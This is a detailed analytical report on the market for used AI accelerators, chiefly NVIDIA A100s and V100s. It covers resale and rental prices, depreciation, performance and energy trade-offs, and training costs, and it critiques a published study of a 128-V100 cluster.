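ServerNews also made a rough estimate of what the main parts would sell for: $24 million for the A100s (or $2,500 each), $3 million for the processors and $1.1 million for the memory. The total of $28.1 million is less than half the asking price. ServerNews still thought the asking price reasonable, since the cluster also includes racks, cooling, power supplies and network adapters. That judgement seems generous, because those extras would have to be worth more than the accelerators, processors and memory combined.

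On the other hand, the memory estimate of about 80 cents a gigabyte looks low in a year when memory prices have risen sharply. If old server memory has become valuable, a dealer may make more money stripping a cluster for parts than selling it to someone who wants to train a model.

HardverFokusz reported that 11 people were watching the listing. According to PCWPlus' *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet*, the listing ended on October 28, and it was unclear whether someone had bought the cluster or the advertisement had expired. Neither PCWPlus nor ServerNews named the previous owner. The 40GB memory suggests an early purchase, since NVIDIA announced the 80GB version only six months after the first A100, but that rules out few possible owners.

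Both figures are asking prices, and a buyer with $60 million would negotiate. Still, the larger listing shows that someone retired thousands of A100s at about the same time and that a dealer thought it worth trying to sell them together.

### Why one A100 costs $2,300 and another $10,800

Cao and colleagues compiled price curves for the V100 and A100. The other evidence on used prices comes mostly from single advertisements, in which the price of what appears to be the same product varies almost fivefold.

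Memory accounts for some of the difference in price. In early 2026, Compeve's *nVIDIA Ampere A100 40GB SXM4 Graphics Accelerator Tensor GPU 699-2G506-0201-100 AI HPC* listed a 40GB A100 module at $2,300, but it had sold out. Another dealer's listing, *NVIDIA A100 80GB SXM4 GPU for HGX Tensor Core AI GPU*, priced an 80GB module at about $5,000. An 80GB chip can hold a model twice as large, so one would expect it to cost about twice as much.

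The price of a used A100 depends heavily on its physical form. The cheap ones are modules, but far more people own servers that take PCIe cards. Servermall's *NVIDIA A100 40Gb* offers a 40GB card for €6,874 before tax, roughly three times the price of Compeve's 40GB module. A buyer who can get a compatible server can therefore pay less for hardware that is better for training, but the modules are unusable without one.

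The Core 4 Solutions prices also cover the servers, network and cooling and, for the smaller cluster, testing and a warranty. Labels such as "new" or "refurbished" are less helpful. For example, Compeve described its $2,300 module as new.

An asking price can differ greatly from what a buyer pays. Notebookcheck reported that a developer, David Noel Ng, bought a server with two GH200s for about $8,000. Each GH200 combines a GPU from the H100's generation with a CPU, and the server's 960GB of memory alone was worth more than Ng paid. A buyer planning a cluster can't count on finding such bargains.

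Pricing these offers per H100-equivalent at 16-bit speed makes them easier to compare with new hardware. The new server is the $600,000 eight-B200 machine that Cao and colleagues priced.

| Offer | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Loose 40GB A100 module | $2,300 | $7,300 |
| Loose 80GB A100 module | $5,000 | $15,900 |
| Cluster of 9,600 40GB A100s | $6,200 | $19,700 |
| Cluster of 240 80GB A100s | $10,800 | $34,300 |
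| New server with eight B200s | $75,000 | $33,000 |

At its asking price, the 240-chip cluster costs slightly more per unit of peak speed than a new B200 server, although the cluster includes a network and cooling and the server doesn't. The B200s use about a third of the electricity for the same peak speed. A startup that could get B200s would have little reason to pay $2.6 million for this cluster, unless it wanted a finished system soon or couldn't afford to build an equivalent system from new parts. The 9,600-chip cluster is about 40% cheaper per unit of peak speed than the new server.

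The largest discounts are on loose modules, which buyers have to assemble with servers, switches and cables they find separately. Much of what a smaller actor saves on used hardware therefore comes from doing work a dealer would otherwise do.

### Rents fell until late 2025, then rose

The argument that old chips soon become worthless relied heavily on falling rental prices, and in the summer and autumn of 2025 that trend looked convincing. Hydra Host's *NVIDIA A100 SXM4 80 GB* listed the 80GB A100 at $1.70 to $2.10 an hour in August, and Hydra Host's *NVIDIA A100 SXM4 40 GB* listed the 40GB version at $1.00 to $1.25 an hour in November. The H100's rental price had fallen much further from its early peak. Most people expected it to keep falling as cloud companies installed B200s, which do the same work more cheaply.

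Instead, H100 rents turned around. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* has the best figures. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against actual deals. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and had risen to $2.35 by March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. (The $2.10 that Silicon Data reported for December is from a different index, so the two can't be put on one curve.)

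SemiAnalysis gives several reasons. People began using freely available models much more in late 2025, and running them takes a lot of chips. Early in 2026, image and video generation and AI agents added to demand. Agents work through long tasks in many steps and use far more computing than chatbots. Meanwhile, server memory had become four or five times as expensive as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, which kept new supply off the market just as demand was rising sharply.

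By March, renters could hardly find an H100 at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked were sold out. Some customers were renewing contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, when the H100 was new.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market, since it sells price data and helps AI labs find GPUs to rent. NVIDIA's management, which has an even larger stake, also reported rising rents. In its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, the company said H100 rents had risen 20% since the start of the year. In November, NVIDIA's finance chief Colette Kress told investors that customers were renewing long leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a report from the China Securities Journal. Many of the increases may have been smaller.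 Even after doubling, a lease signed at the 2025 low would cost $3.40 an hour, well below what the first H100 customers paid.

The evidence for the A100 is weaker. SemiAnalysis found short-term capacity sold out for every type of GPU, but its price index starts with the H100. CoreWeave's contracts into 2029 show that A100s still have paying customers, but not that the price rose.

### Whether old chips lose their value

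The H100 gained value in a year when NVIDIA shipped hundreds of thousands of B200s and B300s. The strong version of the prediction, that old chips would become worthless when better ones arrived, was therefore wrong. Healthy rents were one of Kshirsagar's three conditions for a working resale market, and the market had met that condition by 2026.

A milder version is better supported, because old chips do lose most of their purchase price. Epoch AI takes $12,000 as the price of a new A100, so a $2,300 module has lost about 80% of its value. In its older dataset, Epoch AI assumed that GPU prices fall by 30% a year, based on anecdotes that A100s and H100s sold for about half price after two years. At that rate, a $12,000 chip is worth $2,900 after four years and $2,000 after five, which is consistent with the module's $2,300 price. The cloud companies' much-criticized six-year depreciation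 schedule also roughly matches this price, since writing off a $12,000 chip evenly over six years leaves it valued at $2,000 after five. But the $2,300 price comes from a single advertisement, so it is weak evidence.

The recovery could also reverse. Rents rose because chips were scarce, and the last shortage, in 2023 and 2024, was followed by a long fall in rents that led to widespread pessimism. SemiAnalysis expects prices to keep rising for now, but it names the large clusters of new chips due during 2026 as one of the main things to watch.

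With rents higher, buying used chips looks like a very good deal compared with renting, provided the buyer can keep them busy. At Silicon Data's December 2025 price of $1.35 an hour, an A100 rented out around the clock brings in about $11,800 a year, which is more than Core 4 Solutions asked per chip for either cluster, servers included. Electricity would use up about $900 of that, and staff, buildings and idle time would reduce it further, but an owner who can find customers should still recover the purchase price within a couple of years.

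The most likely reason owners sell at that price is the shortage of power, which affects every data center, according to NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). One megawatt can run 2,500 A100s, which earn about $3,400 an hour in total at $1.35 each. Replacing them with the 1,000 B200s that fit the same power limit raises the owner's income if a B200 rents for more than $3.40 an hour. SemiAnalysis found customers paying Amazon $14 an hour for one at short notice, which is an extreme price, but a quarter of that would be enough.

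But the owner first has to get the B200s, and a thousand of them cost about $37 million at Epoch AI's estimated price. In spring 2026 buyers were waiting until June or July for new installations. An owner who can't get replacements has no reason to give up A100s that are earning money. A shortage therefore reduces the supply of used chips both by making old chips more profitable and by delaying the new ones that would replace them.

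Rental prices matter less to a group that cloud companies refuse to serve than whether enough sellers have stock. Even in a tight market, one dealer was advertising 9,600 A100s to anyone on eBay.

### What would settle the size of the market

A count of retired accelerators would help most in estimating the supply of used ones. A handful of cloud companies own most of the world's accelerators, and they must have records of which models they removed, when, and whether they sold, stored or scrapped them. But they publish only the total value of equipment written off. Even one large company's figures for A100s would make it possible to estimate the supply instead of guessing.

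Resales are harder to count from advertisements, because several brokers can offer the same lot and one seller can list it repeatedly. Records of completed sales would avoid this double counting, particularly if they included each chip's serial number, memory size and form factor. Compute Exchange could publish how many of its requests ended in a delivery and at what price, much as its chief executive's other company already does for rentals.

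Without such figures, only rough bounds are possible. If owners sell 1% of the surviving A100s in a year, perhaps 20,000 chips will be for sale, equivalent to about 6,000 H100s. If they sell 10%, the total rises to 200,000 chips, or 60,000 H100-equivalents. The 9,600-chip listing was about half a percent of all A100s ever sold, so the lower figure is fairly plausible. The higher figure would require about 20 clusters of that size to be sold each year.

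## What older accelerators lose in speed, memory and electricity

Twenty thousand used A100s have about the same combined peak speed as 6,000 H100s. How much training they can do also depends on their memory, the links between them and whether current software still runs on them. Some of these factors reduce the A100's disadvantage, while others make it much worse.

### Speed on paper and in training

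According to their datasheets, an H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100. The speedup in training doesn't match that ratio exactly, because training speed depends on more than arithmetic.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention works out which earlier words matter for the current one, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then puts the result through very large multiplications. Kumar, Temura and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure*, timed both parts on real A100s and H100s. For the three models they tried, the older A100 took three to four times as long as the H100 on the MLP but at most 1.9 times as long on attention.

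The likely reason is memory speed. The MLP is mostly multiplication, so its slowdown is close to the 3.2 on the datasheets. Attention moves a lot of data for each multiplication, and the chips differ less in how fast they can do that. Cao and colleagues list 3,350 gigabytes per second for the H100's memory and 1,555 for the A100's, a ratio of 2.2. (The 1,555 is really the speed of the 40GB A100, which is the version Kumar and colleagues used. The 80GB version is about 30% faster.)

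If an H100 spent two thirds of its time on the MLP and one third on attention, an A100 would need 2.6 to 3.3 times as long for the same step. This estimate leaves out communication between chips, so complete training runs are a better guide.

In the Llama training runs for which Meta published figures, an H100 did as many useful operations per second as 2.6 to 2.9 A100s. Meta trained the largest of its first Llama models, with 65 billion parameters, on 2,048 A100s in 2022 and 2023. Each chip processed about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each A100 did about 150 trillion useful operations a second, or 48% of its peak. For Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta reported 380 to 430 trillion per H100, or 38 to 43% of peak.

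The comparison slightly understates the H100's advantage, because Meta used up to eight times as many H100s and utilization tends to fall as clusters grow. But inference tests also show a gap smaller than 3.2 times. With the same software on both chips, Cao and colleagues found the H100 2.4 times as fast as the A100 on a small Llama model and 2.3 times as fast on a large one. A factor of 2.5 to 3 is probably more realistic for a well-built A100 cluster than 3.2.

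### Electricity

Dividing a chip's peak speed by its rated power gives the number of operations it can do per joule of energy. This is 0.42 trillion for the V100, 0.78 trillion for the A100, 1.41 trillion for the H100 and 2.25 trillion for the B200.

| Older chip | Chips to match one H100 | Energy compared with H100 | Chips to match one B200 | Energy compared with B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 7.9 | 3.4 times | 18 | 5.4 times |
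| A100 | 3.2 | 1.8 times | 7.2 | 2.9 times |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 times |

The energy penalty is much smaller than the speed penalty because the older chips draw less power. An A100 that takes 2.7 times as long as an H100, as in Meta's runs, uses about 1.5 times the energy.

Older accelerators, however, need more servers, which adds to their electricity use. Matching one server of eight B200s takes 58 A100s, which fill eight servers, each with its own processors, memory and fans. Rated power is also a maximum, and chips that spend much of their time waiting for data draw less but still need space and cooling. Without meter readings from comparable runs, the ratios in the table are rough.

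### Number formats

A computer stores a number such as 0.0031 in two parts, some digits and an exponent that sets where the point goes. In a 16-bit format, using more bits for the exponent leaves fewer for the digits. The older 16-bit format, FP16, uses five bits for the exponent. It can't hold numbers above 65,504 and rounds anything much below a ten-millionth to zero. Bfloat16, which Google developed for its own AI chips, uses eight bits for the exponent. It has roughly the range of a 32-bit number but keeps fewer digits.

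Training tolerates low precision better than a narrow range of values. Many of the corrections a training program calculates are so small that FP16 rounds them to zero. Programs avoid this by scaling the calculation up by a large factor and dividing the corrections by it afterwards. If the factor is too large, some numbers overflow, and the program has to discard that step and try a smaller factor.

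NVIDIA designed the V100's fast matrix circuits for FP16 alone and added bfloat16 with the A100. A V100 can store numbers in bfloat16 but must do the arithmetic in 32 bits, at about an eighth of its 16-bit speed, so in practice V100 owners use FP16.

FP16 works well enough for many models, but it becomes riskier as they grow. In early tests on V100s by BigScience, the research collaboration that built the BLOOM language model, training of a 104-billion-parameter model became unstable and did not recover. BigScience suspected FP16 and trained the final model in bfloat16 on A100s. For a smaller actor, a failed run of that kind could be a bigger loss than any of the penalties in the table above.

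The A100 also lacks a less important feature, the 8-bit floating-point format that NVIDIA introduced with the H100, though it does have 8-bit arithmetic for whole numbers, which is useful for inference. The floating-point format doubles peak speed compared with 16 bits, so an H100 at 8 bits has 6.3 times the peak speed of an A100 at 16 bits, and a B200 at 8 bits has 14 times. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit floating point in 2024.

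Developers don't get the full doubling in speed from 8-bit training, because they keep the more sensitive calculations at higher precision and because memory and communication don't speed up to match. Training in 8 bits also takes some skill. A team that would have used 16 bits anyway gives up none of this speedup by buying A100s.

### Why many small chips do worse than a few large ones

Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take two bytes each, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages used to update it. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results.

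One server of eight B200s has 1,440 gigabytes of memory. The same model needs at least 14 A100s with 80GB each, which means two servers, or 28 with 40GB each. On 16GB V100s, it needs 70 chips in nine servers. The chips have to exchange data, and the amount depends on how the developer divides the work.

**Data parallelism**, where copies of the model work through different data, needs few but very large exchanges. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,048 GPUs involves two data-parallel exchanges per step, averaging 4.4 gigabytes.

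**Tensor parallelism** splits the multiplications inside each layer among several chips, which have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In the same example, the chips make 350 exchanges per step of only 67 kilobytes each. This is very little data, but the chips have to wait for every exchange.

**Pipeline parallelism** puts the first few layers on one chip, the next few on another, and so on, like an assembly line. In the example it needs eight small exchanges per step, so slow links delay it least. Its weakness is idle time, since the last chip must wait for the first piece of work to reach it.

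The idle time is easy to calculate. If the line has *s* equally fast stages and the program cuts each batch of data into *m* pieces, the share of time lost is:

idle share = (s − 1) / (m + s − 1)

Chips with little memory hold fewer layers of a model, so they need a pipeline with more stages, which leaves them idle for longer. When a batch is split into 32 pieces, a pipeline with four stages is idle 9% of the time, and one with 16 stages is idle 32% of the time.

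Tensor parallelism is an alternative, but it needs very fast links. *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) compared it with data parallelism on several types of eight-GPU server rented from Amazon. Utilization was about the same for both methods only on the A100 server, where a special switch connects every chip to every other at full speed. This result is discouraging for buyers of PCIe cards, which have slow links.

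Chips can also save memory under data parallelism if each keeps only a slice of the model and fetches the rest from the others when needed, but this requires more communication. Guo and colleagues point out that when a developer combines this method with a pipeline, the chips have to fetch the parameters again for every piece of the batch.

Older chips have faster links relative to their arithmetic speed than newer ones. A V100 module has 2.4 gigabytes per second of link speed within the server for every trillion FLOP/s, an A100 has 1.9, and a B200 has only 0.8. But an owner needs many more of the older chips, so data that would stay on one B200 board has to travel between eight A100 servers or 18 V100 servers. In Core 4 Solutions' 240-chip cluster, each A100's network adapter is about 24 times slower than its links inside the server.

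*AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how many slower chips it takes to match a faster one. It compares two versions of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, the H800 and the much slower H20. It estimates that five H20s equal one H800 in theory, but five couldn't match it in training. The paper's rental prices and costs per token imply that it took nearly nine. The H20's published 16-bit speed of 148 trillion FLOP/s makes the theoretical ratio 6.7, but nine is still about a third more than that.

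Both chips belong to the same generation, so age can't explain the result. It illustrates the risk of replacing one good chip with many weak ones, although Meta's 48% on 2,048 A100s shows that a skilled team with a good network can avoid most of the loss.

### Software that no longer supports the V100

Most developers train models with PyTorch, a free software library. It relies on CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for building programs that run on its chips, and on cuDNN, a collection of ready-made routines for neural networks. Over the past two years, all three have been phasing out support for the V100.

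NVIDIA deprecated cuDNN support for the V100 and all older GPUs in version 9.9, according to its *Release Notes*, and dropped it in later versions. PyTorch's developers then had to choose between supporting the V100 and using an up-to-date cuDNN. According to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*, they chose cuDNN, and from then on V100 owners had to use a PyTorch build based on the older CUDA 12.6.

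PyTorch has now dropped that build as well. Its *Notice* (2026), published in September, names version 2.14 as the last with a ready-made package for the V100. Owners have to compile later versions themselves or stay on an old one. The developers are keeping one automatic test of the CUDA 12.6 build, so they should notice if a change breaks it.

CUDA 13.0 and later can't build programs for the V100. Existing programs will keep working as long as the driver does, and NVIDIA promises in *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* to support the last compatible driver, branch 580, until mid-2028. After that, owners can't count on NVIDIA to fix security flaws in the driver.

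Owners of older accelerators lose the use of software that other people write for newer chips. This is a bigger loss than having to compile PyTorch themselves, which a competent engineer can do in an afternoon. For example, FlashAttention is a widely used program that speeds up attention by moving less data through memory, but its second version, from 2023, doesn't run on V100s.

None of this affects the A100 yet. PyTorch still publishes builds for the A100, H100 and B200. The V100 was about eight years old when CUDA dropped it and will be about 11 when driver support ends, so somebody buying V100s in late 2026 will get less than two years of driver support. If NVIDIA treats the A100 the same way, new versions of CUDA will support it until around 2028 and new drivers until around 2031, which is long enough for most people buying one today.

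### Mixing generations in one cluster

Smaller actors often buy chips a few at a time and end up with more than one kind. Ordinary training software gives every chip the same amount of work, so the faster ones finish early and wait for the slower ones.

Giving the faster chips more layers would help, but they may not have enough memory to hold them. In Guo and colleagues' cluster, the H100s were nearly three times as fast as the A100s but had only about 15% more memory. Their system, Zorse, moves layers to the server's ordinary memory when the chip isn't using them. On 16 identical chips, the most aggressive version of this method cut memory use by 40% but also reduced throughput by 20%.

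They tested Zorse on three mixed clusters of rented GPUs:

| Cluster | Chips | Largest model (parameters) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and A100 | 20 | 65 billion | 52 to 63% |
| A100, V100 and two cheaper types | 64 | 33 billion | 34 to 43% |
| V100 and two cheaper types, in two regions | 128 | 33 billion | 15 to 39% |

These percentages probably overstate how much useful work the system does. To save memory, Zorse discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later, and this measure of utilization normally counts the repeated work. Excluding that work would lower the 63% figure to about 47%, which is still very good for a mixed cluster.

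Guo and colleagues report a gain of up to three times over earlier systems. In their own figures, the gain over the best competitor for each model ranges from 3% to 2.6 times. It is largest for big models, where the other systems run short of memory.

*HARP* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pipeline but divides the model more finely. Most systems assign whole layers to chips, which makes a 40-layer model hard to balance across chips of very different speeds. HARP cuts the model into more than a hundred pieces. Planning at that level used to take over 100 hours, and HARP does it in about 23 minutes. It also starts extra work early on the chips next to a slow link, to keep them busy while data is in transit. On up to 64 GPUs, it trained models 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as the best earlier system.

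Liang and colleagues used slowed-down A100s to simulate V100s in their 64-GPU tests, and used real V100s only in clusters of 12 GPUs. A slowed-down A100 doesn't match a real V100's speed on some tasks, and it may not show every problem an eight-year-old chip would.

The most useful result is the comparison with a uniform cluster, because the other results only show gains over rival software for mixed clusters. A mixed cluster with 93% of the uniform cluster's peak speed achieved 82.7% of its throughput, even though the link between its two halves was 40 times slower than the uniform cluster's network. Mixing therefore reduced throughput by about 11% relative to peak speed, or by 17% if the 82.7% already allows for the difference in peak speed.

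Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, instead set up several pipelines and give the slower ones less data, so a fast chip can do more work without having to hold more of the model. They report speeds up to twice those of earlier systems. Their largest cluster had 1,024 chips, far more than the others, but all were versions of one Chinese accelerator, the Ascend 910B, and the fastest was only a third faster than the slowest. They also tested A100s mixed with RTX 3090 gaming cards, which differ about fourfold in speed, but only on up to 64 chips and with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

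Mixing very different chips works, at least at the scale of a few dozen, but it may not be worth doing. Adding 32 V100s to a cluster of 32 A100s raises peak speed by 40% and the rated power of the chips by 75%. After a mixing loss like HARP's, the speed gain would be roughly 16 to 25%. The V100s would also limit the whole cluster to FP16 and old software. An owner who already has V100s and cheap power might add them, but few people would buy them to do this.

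Reinforcement learning may be a better use for old chips. In it, a model writes many answers to a question, a program scores them, and the model learns from the scores. Writing the answers is inference, which depends mostly on memory speed. It can run on separate chips from the learning. Yan and colleagues could rent 32 H800s, 88 H20s, or 24 of each for about $170 an hour. The mixed cluster, with H20s writing and H800s learning, had up to 1.5 times the throughput of a uniform one. They didn't try A100s, but like the H20, the A100 has more memory speed relative to its arithmetic speed than an H100, so it should also suit the writing role.

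### The cost of 10^24 operations

A training run of 10^24 FLOP is slightly larger than the one that produced the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 2023. At 40% utilization, it takes 93,000 A100-days or 13,000 B200-days. To finish in 90 days, a buyer needs 1,032 A100s or 144 B200s.

The estimate below uses the cheaper of the two complete A100 clusters on sale in 2026, at $6,200 a chip, and new B200 servers at $75,000 a chip. It assumes that electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the site draws twice the chips' rated power. It also assumes that renting space in somebody else's data center (hosting) costs $200 a month per kilowatt, excluding electricity. Hosting rates vary a lot between cities and contracts.

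| Cost of one 90-day run | 1,032 used A100s | 144 new B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $6.4 million | $10.8 million |
| Electricity | $0.21 million | $0.07 million |
| Hosting | $0.50 million | $0.17 million |
| Total | $7.1 million | $11.0 million |

For a single run, the A100s are clearly cheaper, even before adding the cost of a network between the B200 servers, and electricity makes little difference. But at the other cluster's price of $10,800 a chip, the A100s would cost $11.1 million and the B200s would be cheaper from the start.

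Few people buy a thousand chips for one run, though. The A100s cost about $155,000 a month more to power and house, so the B200s become cheaper overall after 28 months of continuous use. Over two years, the A100s are cheaper unless electricity costs more than 19 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three years, the break-even price drops below four cents, and almost everyone pays more than that, so the B200s are cheaper for nearly all buyers.

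Hosting accounts for most of that. A university with an empty machine room and spare power pays only for the extra electricity. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the B200s would then take nearly eight years to become the better choice. Electricity would have to cost 31 cents for that to happen within three years.

The result also depends heavily on utilization. If the A100s reach 30% and the B200s 40%, the buyer needs a third more A100s, and break-even comes after 10 months instead of 28. If the A100s reach 48%, as in Meta's A100 run, it comes after almost four years. If the B200 owner trains in 8 bits and gains, say, 40% in speed, the A100s' advantage lasts only eight months.

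The calculations above assume the hardware is worthless at the end. If both kinds of chip instead lose 30% of their value each year, as Epoch AI assumed for GPUs in general, the B200s lose $1.3 million more than the A100s in the first year, but the A100s cost $1.9 million more to run. A buyer who pays for hosting and can resell the hardware is then better off with B200s almost immediately, though one with a free machine room still does better with A100s.

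A startup that can raise $11 million and get a delivery date should therefore probably buy the B200s. Used A100s make sense for a buyer who has less money, plans only one or two runs, or can't get B200s. The A100s also need about 830 kilowatts of power, compared with 290 for the B200s, and the buyer may have more trouble finding that much power than paying for it.

By March 2026, Cao and colleagues could have replaced their whole cluster of 128 V100s for $22,000, or about $170 a chip including servers and network. Even at 20% utilization, a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP on V100s would cost roughly $900,000 in hardware, $800,000 in electricity and $1.9 million in hosting, half the total for A100s. But it would take 5,144 chips in 643 servers, 40 times the size of that cluster, drawing three megawatts and training in FP16 on software that is going out of support. An order that large would probably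 also push up the price of the chips.

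## Building and running a cluster from used parts

Cao and colleagues have published the most detailed account of a cluster built from used accelerators. Their 128 V100s served language models for a year with few serious breakdowns. But several of their figures for speed and running costs are unreliable, and they never trained a model on the cluster.

### Design and cost

Each of the 16 servers has eight 16GB V100 modules on two boards. The four modules on a board exchange data at 300 gigabytes per second. Every two modules share one 100-gigabit network adapter, so each can exchange data with other servers at only about a 24th of the speed it has within its board.

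The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024. At around $200 each, the V100s made up roughly $25,600, leaving only $400 per server for everything else. By March 2026 the chips would have cost $7,680 and the whole cluster $22,000. The other parts had more than doubled in price, probably in large part because server memory had become so expensive. The chips now make up about a third of the total, so a further fall in V100 prices would save a buyer little. Neither total includes the time spent building the cluster and writing software for it.

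Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to used prices on eBay:

price after *t* months = launch price × e^(−(*t*/τ)^β)

τ is the number of months a chip takes to lose 63% of its launch price, and a β above 1 means the chip loses value faster as it ages. The estimates for the V100, launched at $10,000, are τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43. For the 40GB A100, launched at $12,000, they are τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66.

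They report an almost perfect fit, but the curves predict other prices poorly. The V100 curve gives $715 for May 2024, when they paid $215, perhaps because they bought in bulk. The A100 curve gives about $2,000 for March 2026, close to the market price of $1,900, but then drops to $720 by October, when ServerNews valued the 40GB A100s in the eBay cluster at $2,500 each. Sellers' quotes are a better guide than the curves for planning a purchase.

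### Serving a large model on small chips

The usual programs for running language models, such as vLLM, use tensor parallelism within each server, which needs fast links. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program, which uses pipeline parallelism instead, with as little as one layer on each chip. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, so the pipeline can be up to 80 chips long. The servers' CPUs handle the transfers and fetch the next input while the V100s are still working on the previous one. Each link needs to carry only about 3 gigabytes per second, which the network can handle.

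A long pipeline makes V100s usable for serving a large model, and it suits inference because a steady flow of requests keeps every chip busy. In ordinary training, the pipeline has to empty at the end of each batch so that the program can update the model. With 80 stages and a batch cut into 32 pieces, the chips would be idle 71% of the time.

The table gives the published speeds in tokens per second. The newer accelerators ran the 8-billion-parameter model on one chip and the 70-billion-parameter model on eight.

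| Model and workload | 128 V100s | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, long prompts | 223,936 | 12,451 | 29,343 | 62,651 |
| 8 billion, long answers | 8,128 | 5,919 | 11,506 | 26,037 |
| 8 billion, real conversations | 21,504 | 4,551 | 9,312 | 43,911 |
| 70 billion, long prompts | 1,512 | 8,642 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| 70 billion, long answers | 2,536 | 5,366 | 10,372 | 24,695 |
| 70 billion, real conversations | 3,520 | 3,402 | 5,265 | 41,857 |

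The V100s compare best on the small model with long prompts, where all 128 together are 3.6 times as fast as a B200 that costs ten times as much as the whole set. When the same model generates long answers, a single H100 outperforms the whole cluster.

On the larger model, used A100s were the best value. Eight A100s handled long prompts nearly six times as fast as 128 V100s, and they had the lowest total cost over three years with all four electricity supplies that Cao and colleagues considered. The V100s were cheaper for some other workloads, but only because the paper assumes that they use very little power.

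### Doubts about the speeds

All six speeds for the 128-chip cluster are exact multiples of speeds for a small part of it. The small model's speeds are 32 times those on four chips, and the large model's are eight times those on 16 chips. Separate measurements would be unlikely to give exact multiples, so Cao and colleagues probably calculated the 128-chip speeds by multiplying the smaller results.

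For inference this is a reasonable shortcut, since each group of chips can serve its own users. But the paper's text gives the gain from four chips to 128 as about 7.6 times, not 32. If 7.6 is right, the cluster's best result falls from 224,000 tokens per second to about 53,000, which is less than one B200. The largest group in the results that runs a single copy of a model is 16 chips, or two servers. The paper therefore gives no evidence about how 128 used chips perform together on one job, as training requires.

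Cao and colleagues' results contradict their further claim that their method has a greater advantage with larger models. The 70-billion-parameter model needs almost nine times as much arithmetic per token as the small one. After adjusting for this and for the number of chips, the A100s keep 76% of their speed on long prompts when they move to the larger model, while the V100s keep 6%.

The comparison between the newer chips isn't quite fair either, because the B200 ran a much later version of vLLM than the A100 and H100 did. That may be why it was eight times as fast as the H100 on conversations with the larger model.

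### Electricity

The cluster's chips are rated at a combined 38 kilowatts, but the paper's carbon figures imply that the whole cluster, including cooling, draws only about 9 kilowatts. Excluding the 20% that Cao and colleagues add for cooling and other overheads, that is 60 watts per V100, a fifth of the chip's rating. The same calculation puts the A100 at 83% of its rating and the H100 and B200 at just under 60%. Chips use less power while waiting, but the paper reports no meter reading to support why only the V100's figure should be so low.

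At rated power plus the same 20%, the cluster would use about $48,000 of electricity a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is one and a half times what the cluster cost to build in 2024, and more than twice its March 2026 price. The published figures imply an annual electricity cost of less than $10,000.

The paper's electricity prices also differ between its appendix and its cost tables. Appendix A lists 5.56 cents per kilowatt-hour for both ordinary Chinese power and Chinese wind power, but the price used in the cost tables is about 50% higher for wind. The costs in the tables seem to be based on roughly 4 cents for ordinary Chinese power, 6 cents for Chinese wind and 17 cents for Brazil, which the appendix lists at 12.5 cents. The US price matches the appendix, and the Chinese wind price is close.

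The purchase costs are inconsistent too. The B200 price covers a complete system, but the V100, A100 and H100 prices are for bare chips. An appendix wrongly describes the V100 figure of $7,680 as a full system cost, when it covers only 128 chips at $60 each.

The next table shows the recalculated three-year cost per million tokens for the larger model at US electricity prices. It uses rated power for both chips and the full $22,000 for the V100 cluster.

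| Workload | V100s, as published | V100s, recalculated | A100s, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | $0.26 | $1.17 | $0.07 |
| Long answers | $0.15 | $0.70 | $0.12 |
| Real conversations | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.18 |

The A100 column leaves out servers, but the A100s would be cheaper in every row even if their purchase price were doubled to cover them. Rated power is a maximum, so the true V100 cost is probably between the two columns. Cao and colleagues argue that V100s can be extremely profitable, because one inference company charges $0.88 per million tokens for a model of this size, but at rated power the V100s would lose money at that price on long prompts. All of these figures assume that the chips stay busy around the clock for three years.

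### Reliability

The reliability results are more useful because they are direct counts. Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents in a year. Resetting a chip's connection to its server fixed 32 of them, and restarting software fixed another 18. The other eight were hardware failures: five processors, two network adapters and one GPU.

The paper calculates its 6.25% annual device failure rate by dividing failures of all kinds by the number of GPUs. The failure rate for GPUs alone was 0.8%. The processors failed far more often, with five failures among 32.

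One GPU failure is surprisingly few. In *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, Duffy quotes David Bader, a data scientist, as saying that about 9% of GPUs fail in a year, which would be 11 or 12 in a cluster of this size. The V100s had an advantage because their owners had tested them and thrown out the weak ones before the count began. They may also have run under light loads, if their power use was as low as the paper implies. The result suggests that three years in a data center doesn't wear out most GPUs, but it doesn't show that used GPUs are more reliable than new ones.

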